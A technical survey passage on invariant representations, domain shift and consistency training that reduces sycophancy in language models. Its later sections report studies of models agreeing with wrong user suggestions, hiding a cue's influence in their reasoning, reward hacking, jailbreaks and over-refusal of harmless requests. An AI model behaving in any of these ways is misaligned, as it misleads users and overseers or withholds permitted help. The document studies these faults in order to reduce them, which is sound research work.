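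The networks were trained on ImageNet without labels, and a linear classifier was then fitted to their features. With the same architecture and augmentations, ReLIC was 70.3% accurate and SimCLR, a contrastive method without the penalty, was 69.3% accurate. The difference was larger on corrupted images, where ReLIC scored 76.4 on a standard error measure and SimCLR scored 87.5. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, ReLIC's error was 77.4% and SimCLR's was 81.7%, but an ordinary supervised network did better than both, with an error of 63.9%.

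They also added ReLIC to an agent that plays Atari games. The agent exceeded human performance in 51 of 57 games with ReLIC and 49 with SimCLR, but the original agent, which used neither, did so in 52. A follow-up, *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022), kept both the contrastive loss and the invariance penalty.

### Weaker conditions on pairs

Later work relaxed the requirement that every pair share the same content. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) considers several views of one scene, where different groups of views may share different variables. A network can recover the block of variables shared within each group if the size of each block is known.

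Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, reduced many such results to two requirements. The representation must respect a known invariance, and it must keep all the information about the invariant variables. The invariance need not come from a causal intervention. They showed this with a chain of three variables, z₁ → z₂ → z₃. They gave z₂ a new distribution but still generated z₃ from the old z₂. This makes no causal sense, but it leaves the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged. A network trained to match these distributions recovered z₁ and z₃ with an R² of about 0.87, but z₂ with an R² of only 0.07.

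This network used no pairs, but it is consistent with the XOR example because the theorem assumes that any function that depends on the changing variables would violate the known invariance. The XOR model does not meet this assumption, since it depends on the lamp and still has the same distribution of outputs in either lighting.

*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses data from several settings instead of pairs. In an earlier example, one action gave outcome U, and data from one setting could not show whether the alternative action would give U or 1 − U. When high values of U are more common in a second setting, the alternative action leads to mostly high outcomes there if it gives U, and mostly low ones if it gives 1 − U.

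They proved that a base setting and two sufficiently different others are enough to identify counterfactuals in models with any number of variables. The causal relations must be free of cycles, invertible and the same in every setting, and the distribution of every noise term must change between settings. The causal variables must also be observed and have no hidden common causes. The retina example violates the last two conditions, because the data are pixels and age affects both disease and lighting. Their experiments used simulated data and tested only whether the method found the order of causes.

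### Content that a later task does not need

All these theorems define the variables to be recovered by what stays the same in the training data. In self-supervised learning, the choice of augmentation therefore determines what counts as content. If a program blurs retina photographs until small haemorrhages disappear, the haemorrhages count as style, and a successful network discards them. A loss of accuracy could reveal this mistake if the data had labels, but without them the objective can reach its minimum and the mistake can go unnoticed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution in medical imaging for this reason.

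The opposite mistake is leaving a spurious factor unchanged. Suppose one hospital's camera prints a small mark in the corner of each photograph and no augmentation removes it. The mark then counts as content, and maximising entropy rewards the network for recording it. A classifier trained later on the features can use the mark to predict the disease. Enforcing agreement more strongly would not help, because both copies contain the same mark.

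Removing such a factor afterwards would be easier if each content variable had its own feature, but block-identifiability does not guarantee this. One network might encode an object's horizontal and vertical positions as two features, while another encodes their sum and difference. Both hold the same information, but deleting a single feature removes horizontal position only in the first network.

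*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) separates such variables by letting them vary between copies. Suppose a program shifts the copies of one image with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The two positions vary independently, but their sum and difference have a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3. The program must use different ratios of the two variances for different images, because rescaling the features could cancel out a constant ratio. Smith records the variances and supplies them during training. For content that is normally distributed within each image's copies, Smith proved that the method identifies each variable up to order, scale and shift.

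On images of simple shapes, the average correlation between each feature and its matching variable rose from 0.84 to 0.93, while the features together predicted the variables about as well as before. When the settings varied most between images, the correlation fell to 0.58. The method also used transformations aimed at position and size, so the designer had to know in advance which variables to separate.

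## When an invariant representation predicts well in a new domain

A predictor can do badly in a new clinic even if the representation it is built on ignores the lighting completely. The equivalence theorem establishes only that ideal consistency training yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor for the training data. How well that predictor works in a new clinic depends on how that clinic differs from the training clinics.

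### Shifts in a hidden common cause

Wang and Veitch study domains that differ only in the distribution of the hidden common cause U. If e labels the domain, then

P_e(X, Y) = ∫ P₀(X, Y, Z | U) P_e(U) dZ dU

where P₀ is the same in every domain. The two clinics from the beginning fit this description, because they differ only in how many of their patients are old. A clinic where nurses left the lamp on for everybody would not fit, because lighting would no longer depend on age in the same way.

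U may not be a common cause of the label and the invariant part of X. Wang and Veitch proved that exactly three families of causal graphs satisfy these requirements:

| Structure | Example | What stays the same in every domain | What invariance guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Disease and lighting affect a retina photograph | How the invariant part is distributed for each label | The risk changes only with the label frequencies |
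| Confounded outcome | Readers judge whether a review is helpful, and Z is how upbeat its writer is | How the invariant part is distributed overall | Nothing without further assumptions |
| Confounded descendant | A model predicts disease from tests that reflect its causes and its effects, and Z is patient demographics | How the label depends on the invariant part | The same best predictor everywhere |

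For the first structure, suppose an invariant model misses 10% of patients with retinopathy and wrongly refers 5% of healthy ones in both of two clinics. Retinopathy affects 25% of patients in the first clinic and 37% in the second, so the overall error rises only from 6.25% to 6.85%. The best probability of disease to report after a positive result does change, from 86% in the first clinic to 91% in the second. Anyone who knows the new disease rate can correct for this by multiplying the first clinic's odds of disease by 1.76.

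Veitch and colleagues exclude such changes in their Theorem 4.2. They call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in the hidden common cause or in how cases enter the data. If the label causes the input, the best invariant predictor under squared error or cross-entropy is the same in two causally compatible domains. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the probability of a label given the invariant part depends only on the label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant part for each label, which are the same in both domains.

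If the input causes the label, the theorem also requires Z to be purely spurious. It then covers associations that come from selection alone. It covers associations from a hidden common cause only if that cause and the invariant part also have separate, additive effects on the label.

An invariant representation can predict poorly in a new domain if the relationship between its features and the label changes. Suppose half of all product reviews are long, regardless of the product or the writer's mood. Readers find 80% of long book reviews helpful and 20% of short ones, and for electronics the percentages are reversed. A model that uses only length is invariant to the writer's mood. If 90% of the training reviews are about books, it learns to predict that long reviews are helpful and short ones are not, and is right 74% of the time. On a site where 90% of reviews are about electronics, it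 is right only 26% of the time, even though half of all reviews are helpful in both the training data and the new site.

With a confounded descendant, the invariant part consists of the direct causes of the disease. The disease depends on them in the same way everywhere, so the best predictor based on them never changes. Its accuracy can change, for example if one hospital sees more borderline patients.

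### What an invariant model gives up

These guarantees compare an invariant predictor only with other invariant predictors. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) notes that even a good invariant predictor may be far from optimal in a given domain. The paper therefore also aims for a representation on which a predictor for a new domain can be trained from a few examples.

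Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 4.4 compares the best invariant predictor with the minimax predictor, which has the lowest worst-case loss over all causally compatible domains. Under the conditions of Theorem 4.2, the two coincide if Z is purely spurious and every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another. In the two-bit example, colour may agree with the label 90% of the time in training, but the association is reversed in some compatible domain, so a classifier that relies on colour does badly in the worst case. The invariant classifier is right 75% of the time, so a classifier that follows colour still beats it in any domain where colour agrees with the label more often than that.

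When Z is not purely spurious, the invariant predictor may discard information that is useful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues give the counterexample of an input that equals 1 only if Y and Z are both 1. In a retinal version, Y is whether the patient has the disease, Z is whether the lamp is on, and the photograph shows a lesion exactly when both are true. A visible lesion proves disease in any clinic. But switching off the lamp would remove the lesion from the photograph, so an invariant model must give the same output whether or not the photograph shows a lesion. If half of the patients have the disease, the model is right for 50% of them.

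A model that diagnoses the disease whenever it sees a lesion is right for 60% of patients if the lamp is on for 20% of those with the disease, and for 90% if it is on for 80% of them. A model that reports a 100% probability of disease when a lesion is visible and 50% otherwise has a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, compared with 0.69 for the constant prediction. Hard consistency with darkened copies would therefore hurt performance here, although Wang and Veitch write that label-preserving augmentation won't hurt performance in new domains.

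*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the unstable features of an image contain information about the label beyond what the stable features provide within each domain, the best predictor for that domain has a lower loss than any predictor restricted to stable features. This result concerns a predictor fitted to that domain. If the association between colour and the label reverses, colour remains just as informative, but a model trained before the reversal still applies the old association.

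### Matching distributions across domains

Besides using transformed copies, one can pursue invariance by taking data from several domains and requiring some distribution involving φ(X) to be the same in all of them. Wang and Veitch showed which requirement follows from counterfactual invariance in each structure. If the label causes the input, φ(X) must be independent of the domain given Y. With a confounded outcome, φ(X) must be independent of the domain without conditioning on Y. With a confounded descendant, Y must be independent of the domain given φ(X). These conditions resemble those of Veitch and colleagues, but they require domain labels instead of observations of Z.

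Choosing the wrong condition can make a model more dependent on Z. A perfect detector of retinopathy would give a positive result for 25% of patients in the first clinic and 37% in the second, so a penalty on differences in overall output between clinics would count against it. A model that detects the disease only in photographs taken with the lamp off would give a positive result for 7.5% of patients in the first clinic and 7.9% in the second, because the second clinic has more sick patients but photographs more of them with the lamp on. The penalty would favour this model, although its result depends on the lamp for every patient with the disease. Penalising differences within each label would favour the perfect detector instead.

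Wang and Veitch showed a similar failure with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which one predictor is best in every training domain. They used two-bit data with different label frequencies in each domain. When the label caused both bits, IRM still used colour. For digits with X₁ = +1, its log-odds were 2.53 in one colour and −0.93 in the other. This classifier would be right in only 42.5% of test cases. Reweighting the domains to equal label frequencies gave the nearly invariant solution described earlier. When shape caused the label instead, plain IRM found the invariant solution, and the reweighted version gave log-odds of 0 for every digit.

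The choice of condition also affected predictions on real text. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews in which sentiment matched the label 30% of the time, then tested them on reviews with other match rates. When the text caused the label, classifiers given ordinary training did worse than chance once the match rate reached 80%. Whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the highest accuracy in the worst domain but lowered accuracy in the training domain.

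Even the right condition can remove only associations that vary between the training domains. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) observes that patterns shared by all the training domains often mix meaningful features with spurious ones. For example, if every training clinic had the same mix of ages, comparing them would reveal nothing about the lamp.

Ideal augmentation avoids both difficulties because the equivalence theorem holds for all three structures and needs only one domain. It instead requires knowing how a change in Z affects an input.

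### Tests on real shifts

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods on six datasets, including tissue slides from several hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras, by training more than 85,000 models. When the label was correlated with an irrelevant attribute in training, augmenting the data with copies made by CycleGAN gave the most consistent improvement. When some values of the attribute were rare, pretraining on ImageNet helped most consistently. No method was best across all datasets and shifts. Wang and Veitch, who had already seen these results, suggest that the generated copies worked well because they in effect match distributions within each label, which suits benchmarks where the label mostly causes the input.

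*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should not ignore everything that varies between domains. A fixed wildlife camera, for example, always photographs the same background. The number of trees in it does not help identify an animal, but the habitat does, since no wild elephants live in Guatemalan forests. The paper's targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has also recorded its species. For bird calls, it mixes the call into another recording from the same region.

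To test whether habitat matters, they also pasted animals and calls into backgrounds from anywhere. The table gives macro F1 on new cameras and microphones, a score that combines missed and false detections and weights all species equally:

| Augmentation | Wildlife photographs | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Best competing method | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| Any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
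| Background with a suitable habitat | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Ignoring the habitat lowered the score by 1.8 and 4.1 points, but pasting onto any background was still better than no augmentation. Hospitals stain tissue slides in slightly different colours, and randomly varying the stain raised accuracy at new hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method.

For augmentation-only training, the equivalence theorem requires the new value of Z to be independent of the label. The wildlife augmentation deliberately breaks this condition by using the label to choose the background, which preserves the association between species and habitat. It can also preserve a spurious association, because if only one camera has recorded a species, all augmented copies of that species' images show the same trees.

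Gao and colleagues also analysed linear regression with unlimited data from a limited number of domains. Even then, habitat and background detail may be associated by chance because few combinations of the two are observed, and more photographs from the same cameras do not remove that association. In their simulations, 5 domain-dependent features were useful and 500 were spurious. A model that ignores all 505 has the same excess loss however many domains it is trained on. For these settings and 200 domains, their bounds imply that ordinary training has at least 60% of that excess loss, and targeted augmentation at most about 6%.

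The gains were smaller with CLIP, a large model already trained on images and text. Targeted augmentation raised its score on wildlife photographs from 43.5% to 45.5% and its accuracy on tissue slides from 96.0% to 97.1%. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of more than 40 methods for labelling the parts of an image, describes a general move towards building on such pretrained models. Another obstacle is that somebody has to design targeted augmentations by hand for each dataset, as *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) notes.

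More recently, Diaz and colleagues compared methods for outlining organs and lesions in three-dimensional scans. The table gives Dice scores, which measure overlap with the correct outline and reach 100 for a perfect match. All three methods used extensive standard augmentation. The second added random image filters and mixing, and the third, MaskGen, combined the scan with features from a network trained to ignore differences between scanners:

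| Change from training to test | Standard augmentation | Filters and mixing | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| Heart, moderate to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Abdominal MRI, new phase | 25.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| Prostate MRI, new hospital | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

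MaskGen hides random channels of its input during training so that the model cannot rely on the scan alone. On validation data, models that used only the stable features scored 0.5 to 5.9 points below the best version that combined them with the scan. This fits the argument that invariance discards useful information, but the network's features are only approximately invariant and may lack detail for other reasons.

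None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a consistency penalty or settles how to tune a method for an unseen domain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives nine methods the same data and tuning budget, and selects settings only by performance on the training domains. This selection rule is fair, but it has the same drawback as choosing λ by training-domain performance.

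### Augmentation as an intervention

Instead of accuracy in a new domain, Akbar and colleagues consider whether augmentation can improve estimates of a causal effect. In their model, the input X affects the outcome through a function f, and a hidden common cause C influences both:

Y = f(X) + ε(C) + noise

Ordinary regression attributes part of C's influence to X. Transformations that leave f unchanged act as interventions on the input and weaken the association between the altered features and the outcome.

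Suppose that Y = X₁ + C and X₂ = C + noise, where X₁ is independent of C, and C and the noise each have variance 1. X₂ has no effect on Y, but regression gives it a weight of ½ because it is correlated with C. Adding further noise of variance 2 to X₂ reduces this weight to ¼, and noise of variance 8 reduces it to 1/10. If C influenced X₁ instead, regression would overestimate the effect of X₁, and adding noise to an unrelated X₂ would not correct this. Adding noise to X₁ would change the outcome, so the method does not allow it.

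Akbar and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data. It states that augmentation that leaves f unchanged never increases the error in the estimated effect, measured by the average squared difference from f. To see when it reduces the error, let Σ be the covariance of the inputs, b the covariance between the inputs and the part of Y that they do not cause, and A the covariance of the added noise. The error in the weights is

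Σ⁻¹b without augmentation, and (Σ + A)⁻¹b with it

The improvement is strict unless AΣ⁻¹b = 0, meaning the noise adds no variation in any direction in which ordinary regression is wrong. The paper states the condition as orthogonality between the augmentation and the input's association with the unexplained part of Y. The two conditions are equivalent when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but not in general.

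Akbar and colleagues also propose a stronger method based on instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that changes the input and affects the outcome only through that input. The random parameters of a transformation change the input, but by design they have no effect on the outcome, so they cannot identify f by themselves. The method therefore adds the ordinary loss, with weight α, to the instrumental-variable loss. In the linear case, this has the same effect as multiplying the variance of the augmentation by 1 + 1/α. In the example above, with noise of variance 2, setting α = 0.1 reduces the weight on X₂ from ¼ to about 0.04. In simulations with limited data, intermediate values of α worked best.

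In one experiment with real measurements, a laptop screen showed 3 × 3 pixel images, a webcam recorded them as the input, and a light sensor measured the outcome. A hidden common cause controlled two lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the sensor. On an error scale from 0 (the correct effect) to 1, the average over 12 datasets was 0.83 for ordinary regression, 0.71 with Gaussian noise added to the images, 0.62 with rotations and flips, and 0.51 with randomly rearranged pixels. Unlike adding noise, rearranging pixels preserves the total brightness, which presumably matters most to the sensor.

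The instrument-based method reduced the error further with Gaussian noise, to 0.64, but made almost no difference with the other transformations. The standard errors were about 0.08, so the evidence that augmentation helps is much stronger than the evidence that the additional step does. RICE, the worst-case consistency penalty, had an error of about 0.96, although Akbar and colleagues used fewer original examples with it to offset its extra copies.

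On the coloured digits, augmenting the images with small changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position substantially improved accuracy when the association between colour and label reversed. These changes did not replace one colour with the other, so augmentation can help without producing every potential outcome.

The theory requires the input to affect the outcome, so it could apply when the outcome is a specialist's reading of a retina photograph, but not when it is the patient's true condition.

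## Consistency training of language models

A program can sometimes produce a counterfactual text input exactly, because inserting a sentence into a prompt gives a prompt that a user might have typed. Darkening a photograph, by comparison, only approximates how the scene would have looked under a dimmer lamp. Researchers have used exact text edits of this kind to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

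Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I think the answer is B". The input X is the prompt, the label Y is the correct option, and the cue Z is the option the user suggests, if any. The question alone is the clean prompt, and the question with the cue is the wrapped prompt. The transformation is a program that inserts the cue. It preserves the label if the user's opinion would have changed nothing else in the prompt. It enumerates the potential outcomes only if it can produce every suggestion, in every wording and position a user might choose.

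Training teaches the model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it originally responded to the clean version. The original responses serve as fixed targets, so training doesn't require correct answers, and the model can't satisfy the objective by giving one answer to every question. However, the model also learns to repeat any mistakes in those responses.

### When a suggestion is worth ignoring

In the retina example, lighting was associated with disease only through the patient's age. But the correct answer Y influences what a knowledgeable user believes, and is therefore a cause of the user's suggestion Z. A model that ignores Z then discards evidence about Y.

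Suppose that a model gives option A a probability of 40% and options B, C and D 20% each without a cue, and that the user then suggests B. If such users are right 70% of the time and otherwise pick each wrong option equally often, Bayes' rule raises B to 64% and lowers A to 18%. If they are right 25% of the time, the suggestion carries no information and B stays at 20%. If they are never right, B falls to zero. Ignoring the cue is therefore best only when users are right exactly as often as chance.

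### Matching the words

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer clean questions, half of the time with written-out reasoning. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompt-response pairs to produce the same text in response to wrapped prompts. In the terms used earlier, this is augmentation-only training with the model's own answers as labels.

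In each wrapped prompt, the user suggested a randomly chosen option, which was sometimes the correct one. This corresponds to the user who does as well as chance, and it meets the condition that the new value of Z is independent of the label. If every suggestion had been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

They tested the model on new sets of questions, with the trained cue and with eight other kinds. A control model had the same fine-tuning without any cues. For most cues, the table shows by how many percentage points the cue raised the share of answers that gave a particular wrong option. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer:

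| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black squares mark the answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT worked better with varied training cues. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and a negated version, and varied the suggestion's position in the prompt. The average reduction on untrained cues was 37%, compared with 20% when they used a single wording. BCT had almost no effect on sensitivity to the order of the answers, perhaps because swapping two answers inserts no text for the model to ignore.

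### Matching the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that matches the model's internal state, activation consistency training (ACT). A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a vector for each token of text, and each layer adds to it. These vectors are the residual stream. ACT minimises

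average over t and l of ‖h(t, l; wrapped, θ) − h(t, l; clean, θ₀)‖²

where h is the residual-stream vector at token t and layer l, θ are the parameters in training, and θ₀ are the original parameters, which stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens after the point where the two prompts differ, because matching more positions made training unstable.

An experiment before training tested whether matching activations could help. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, were recorded on clean prompts and copied over its activations on wrapped prompts. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations of a single layer raised it to 65%. The copying stopped when the model began its answer, so the cue could still affect the answer.

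They then trained five models on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, and tested them on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on MMLU questions without a cue:

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
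| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

On Gemma 2 2B, ACT improved results less than half as much as copying activations did. The comparison is not quite fair, because copying covered every position in the prompt, while training covered only the shared ending.

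When Irpan and colleagues used old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo as training targets for Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of the model's own answers, Gemini's accuracy without a cue fell to 66.4%. Both consistency methods made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. BCT was more effective but also more likely to make models refuse harmless requests.

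Activation consistency training (ACT) and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways. BCT increased the distance between the activations on clean and wrapped prompts, while ACT hardly reduced the loss that BCT minimises. Training a model to give more consistent outputs can therefore make its activations less consistent.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two more internal targets, attention patterns and the activations inside the feed-forward blocks. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately. On their held-out test, matching attention patterns left 2% of the original sycophancy and matching feed-forward activations left 19%, averaged over five models. Both did better than BCT. The three internal methods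 changed the residual stream along a shared direction, and BCT changed it along a different one.

The best target depends on the behaviour, as internal matching did worse on another problem. After a user rejects its answers many times in a row, Gemma 3 27B begins to write replies that resemble distress. BCT nearly eliminated these replies, whereas all three internal methods made them more common.

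### Suggestions that happen to be right

All these tests of sycophancy used cues that pointed to wrong answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, asked whether a trained model still follows a user who is right. They compared four methods (BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching) on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 1,213 training questions. Each question was preceded by a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of the questions.

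Rate matching comes from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. BCT trains a model on reasoning that never mentions the cue, so a model that still followed the cue might learn to hide its influence. Rate matching instead compares how often the model gives the suggested answer with the cue, p, and without it, p₀. In Gupta and colleagues' version, the model answers each question 128 times in each condition, and each answer given with the cue earns the reward

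−(p − p₀)(y − p)

where y is 1 if the answer is the suggested one and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.3, the suggested answer earns −0.12 and any other answer 0.28, so training makes the suggested answer less common. When the rates are equal, every reward is zero.

Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched those predictions. All four methods made both models follow the trained cue less often when it was wrong. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to 35% with BCT and to 4% with rate matching. The methods had less effect on five other kinds of cue, and BCT had no effect on them in Llama.

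As they had predicted, every method also made both models follow correct cues less often. In a further comparison that they had not planned, they took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training, with the cue placed before the answer options:

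| Model and method | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, attention matching | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, rate matching | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

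Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar finding by Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's.

One interpretation, based on the theory of counterfactual invariance, is that consistency makes the model's answer independent of the cue, so a correct cue loses its influence along with a wrong one. This would do no harm if the cue were purely spurious, but a real user's suggestion is sometimes informative. On this reading, the training worked as designed, and the mistake was to treat the suggestion as irrelevant.

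Other explanations are possible. About 80% of the training suggestions were wrong, which by itself teaches models some distrust of suggestions. The models may also have been unable to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. They had answered these questions wrongly on their own, and even before training they followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones.

One of Gupta and colleagues' experiments is evidence that the invariance objective alone does not explain the result. They changed BCT's targets so that the model learned the correct answer whenever the suggestion was correct. Where the suggestion was wrong, they kept only the questions that the model had already answered correctly. These targets reward following correct suggestions and resisting wrong ones. On Gemma, training still reduced the influence of correct suggestions slightly more than that of wrong ones,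 and on Llama it did not clearly reduce how often the model followed wrong ones. Fine-tuning a small model on about a thousand questions may more easily teach it to give every suggestion less weight than to judge each one.

### Suggestions in a new place

Gupta and colleagues also moved the cue. The next table shows the share of wrong-cue following that each method removed, where a negative number means that the model followed wrong cues more often than before:

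| Model and method | Before the question (trained) | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91.2% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92.4% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, attention matching | 92.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
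| Llama, rate matching | 97.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

The figures for rate matching on Gemma are too favourable because that model had come to prefer the letter D, so it often ignored suggestions of other letters whatever the prompt. A stricter count that allows for this gives 18% just after the options and 10% at the end. On Llama, the corresponding figures are 63% and 51%.

Under the enumeration premise, the effect may fade because the training cues all appeared in one position, so the model was never trained to ignore cues elsewhere. Chua and colleagues had varied the position of their training cues. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, using four positions, BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt in both models. On Llama, however, this change halved BCT's effect on cues before the question.

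Gaps in the cue positions covered by training cannot fully explain the difference, because rate matching on Llama and a version of BCT on Gemma, with the loss computed on the answers alone and a higher learning rate, were trained with cues in only one position and still worked fairly well in the others. The greater initial strength of cues near the end does not explain it either. Among cues of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama removed 82% of wrong-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

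The architecture may also contribute. In these models, a token can draw only on the text before it. A cue placed before the question can therefore influence the activations of the whole question, and ACT and attention matching train the model to prevent this. A cue at the end cannot affect those activations, so it can influence the answer only by a shorter route, on which the training had less effect.

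### What remains inside the model

Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. To test whether consistency training had removed this circuit, they took questions where a trained model still followed a wrong cue and replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, while replacing the activations of random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the models without consistency training, replacing the activations of the identified heads corrected 82% of the errors on Gemma and 65% on Llama.

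The circuit is therefore still in use when the training fails. For ACT and attention matching, most of the change is in earlier layers. Copying the attention weights of one early block from the trained model into the original reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers. Training appears to reduce what reaches the circuit or how strongly the circuit acts. This fits the earlier results for finite penalties, which reduced a model's dependence on colour without removing it. The result could also have a simpler cause, since each method trained only a small set of added weights for one pass through the data, and the circuit may serve other purposes.

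Fine-tuning without cues can produce part of BCT's effect. On Gemma, fine-tuning on the model's own answers to clean prompts achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the cue BCT was trained on. On Llama, the same control increased cue following.

### When the model's own answer is the problem

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their jailbreak data to avoid this. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. They fine-tuned open models to have particular faults, then applied seven methods that train a model to be consistent with itself, including ACT and BCT.

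Both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The rate fell by 55 percentage points with ACT and 49 with BCT, but sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT. The increase was consistent across runs for ACT, whereas BCT reduced sycophancy in 35% of runs.

Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were sycophantic to begin with, so the target responses were often sycophantic too. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 20 points on average in the base versions but had almost no net effect in the instruction-tuned versions.

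Another problem is that their example of a training pair changes the question as well as the cue, so it does not isolate a change in Z. In the clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped prompt, the user proposes 14 and asks whether this is right. The facts are the same, but a good reply to the wrapped prompt has to begin by correcting the user. The faulty models had also learned from conversations in which the user's answer was always correct, so agreeing with the user was the right policy in that data, just as following colour was for the coloured digits.

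### Renaming variables

Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, edited questions from the CLadder benchmark, which state probabilities and ask about cause and effect. Yu replaced variable names such as "husband" and "alarm" with placeholders such as X₂ and X₃. This doesn't change the numbers, the causal relations or the correct answer, so a model that reasons from the stated probabilities should answer both versions alike. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 62.5% of the original questions correctly and 54.5% of the renamed ones.

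Vernier trains on both versions with the correct answers, and adds a KL penalty on the difference between the model's two distributions over the possible answers. The table compares several kinds of training by the gap in accuracy that remains:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Original minus renamed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 points |
| Original questions only | 9.5 |
| Original questions, consistency under dropout | 18.5 |
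| Both versions, no penalty | 1.0 |
| Both versions and penalty (average of three runs) | −2.5 |

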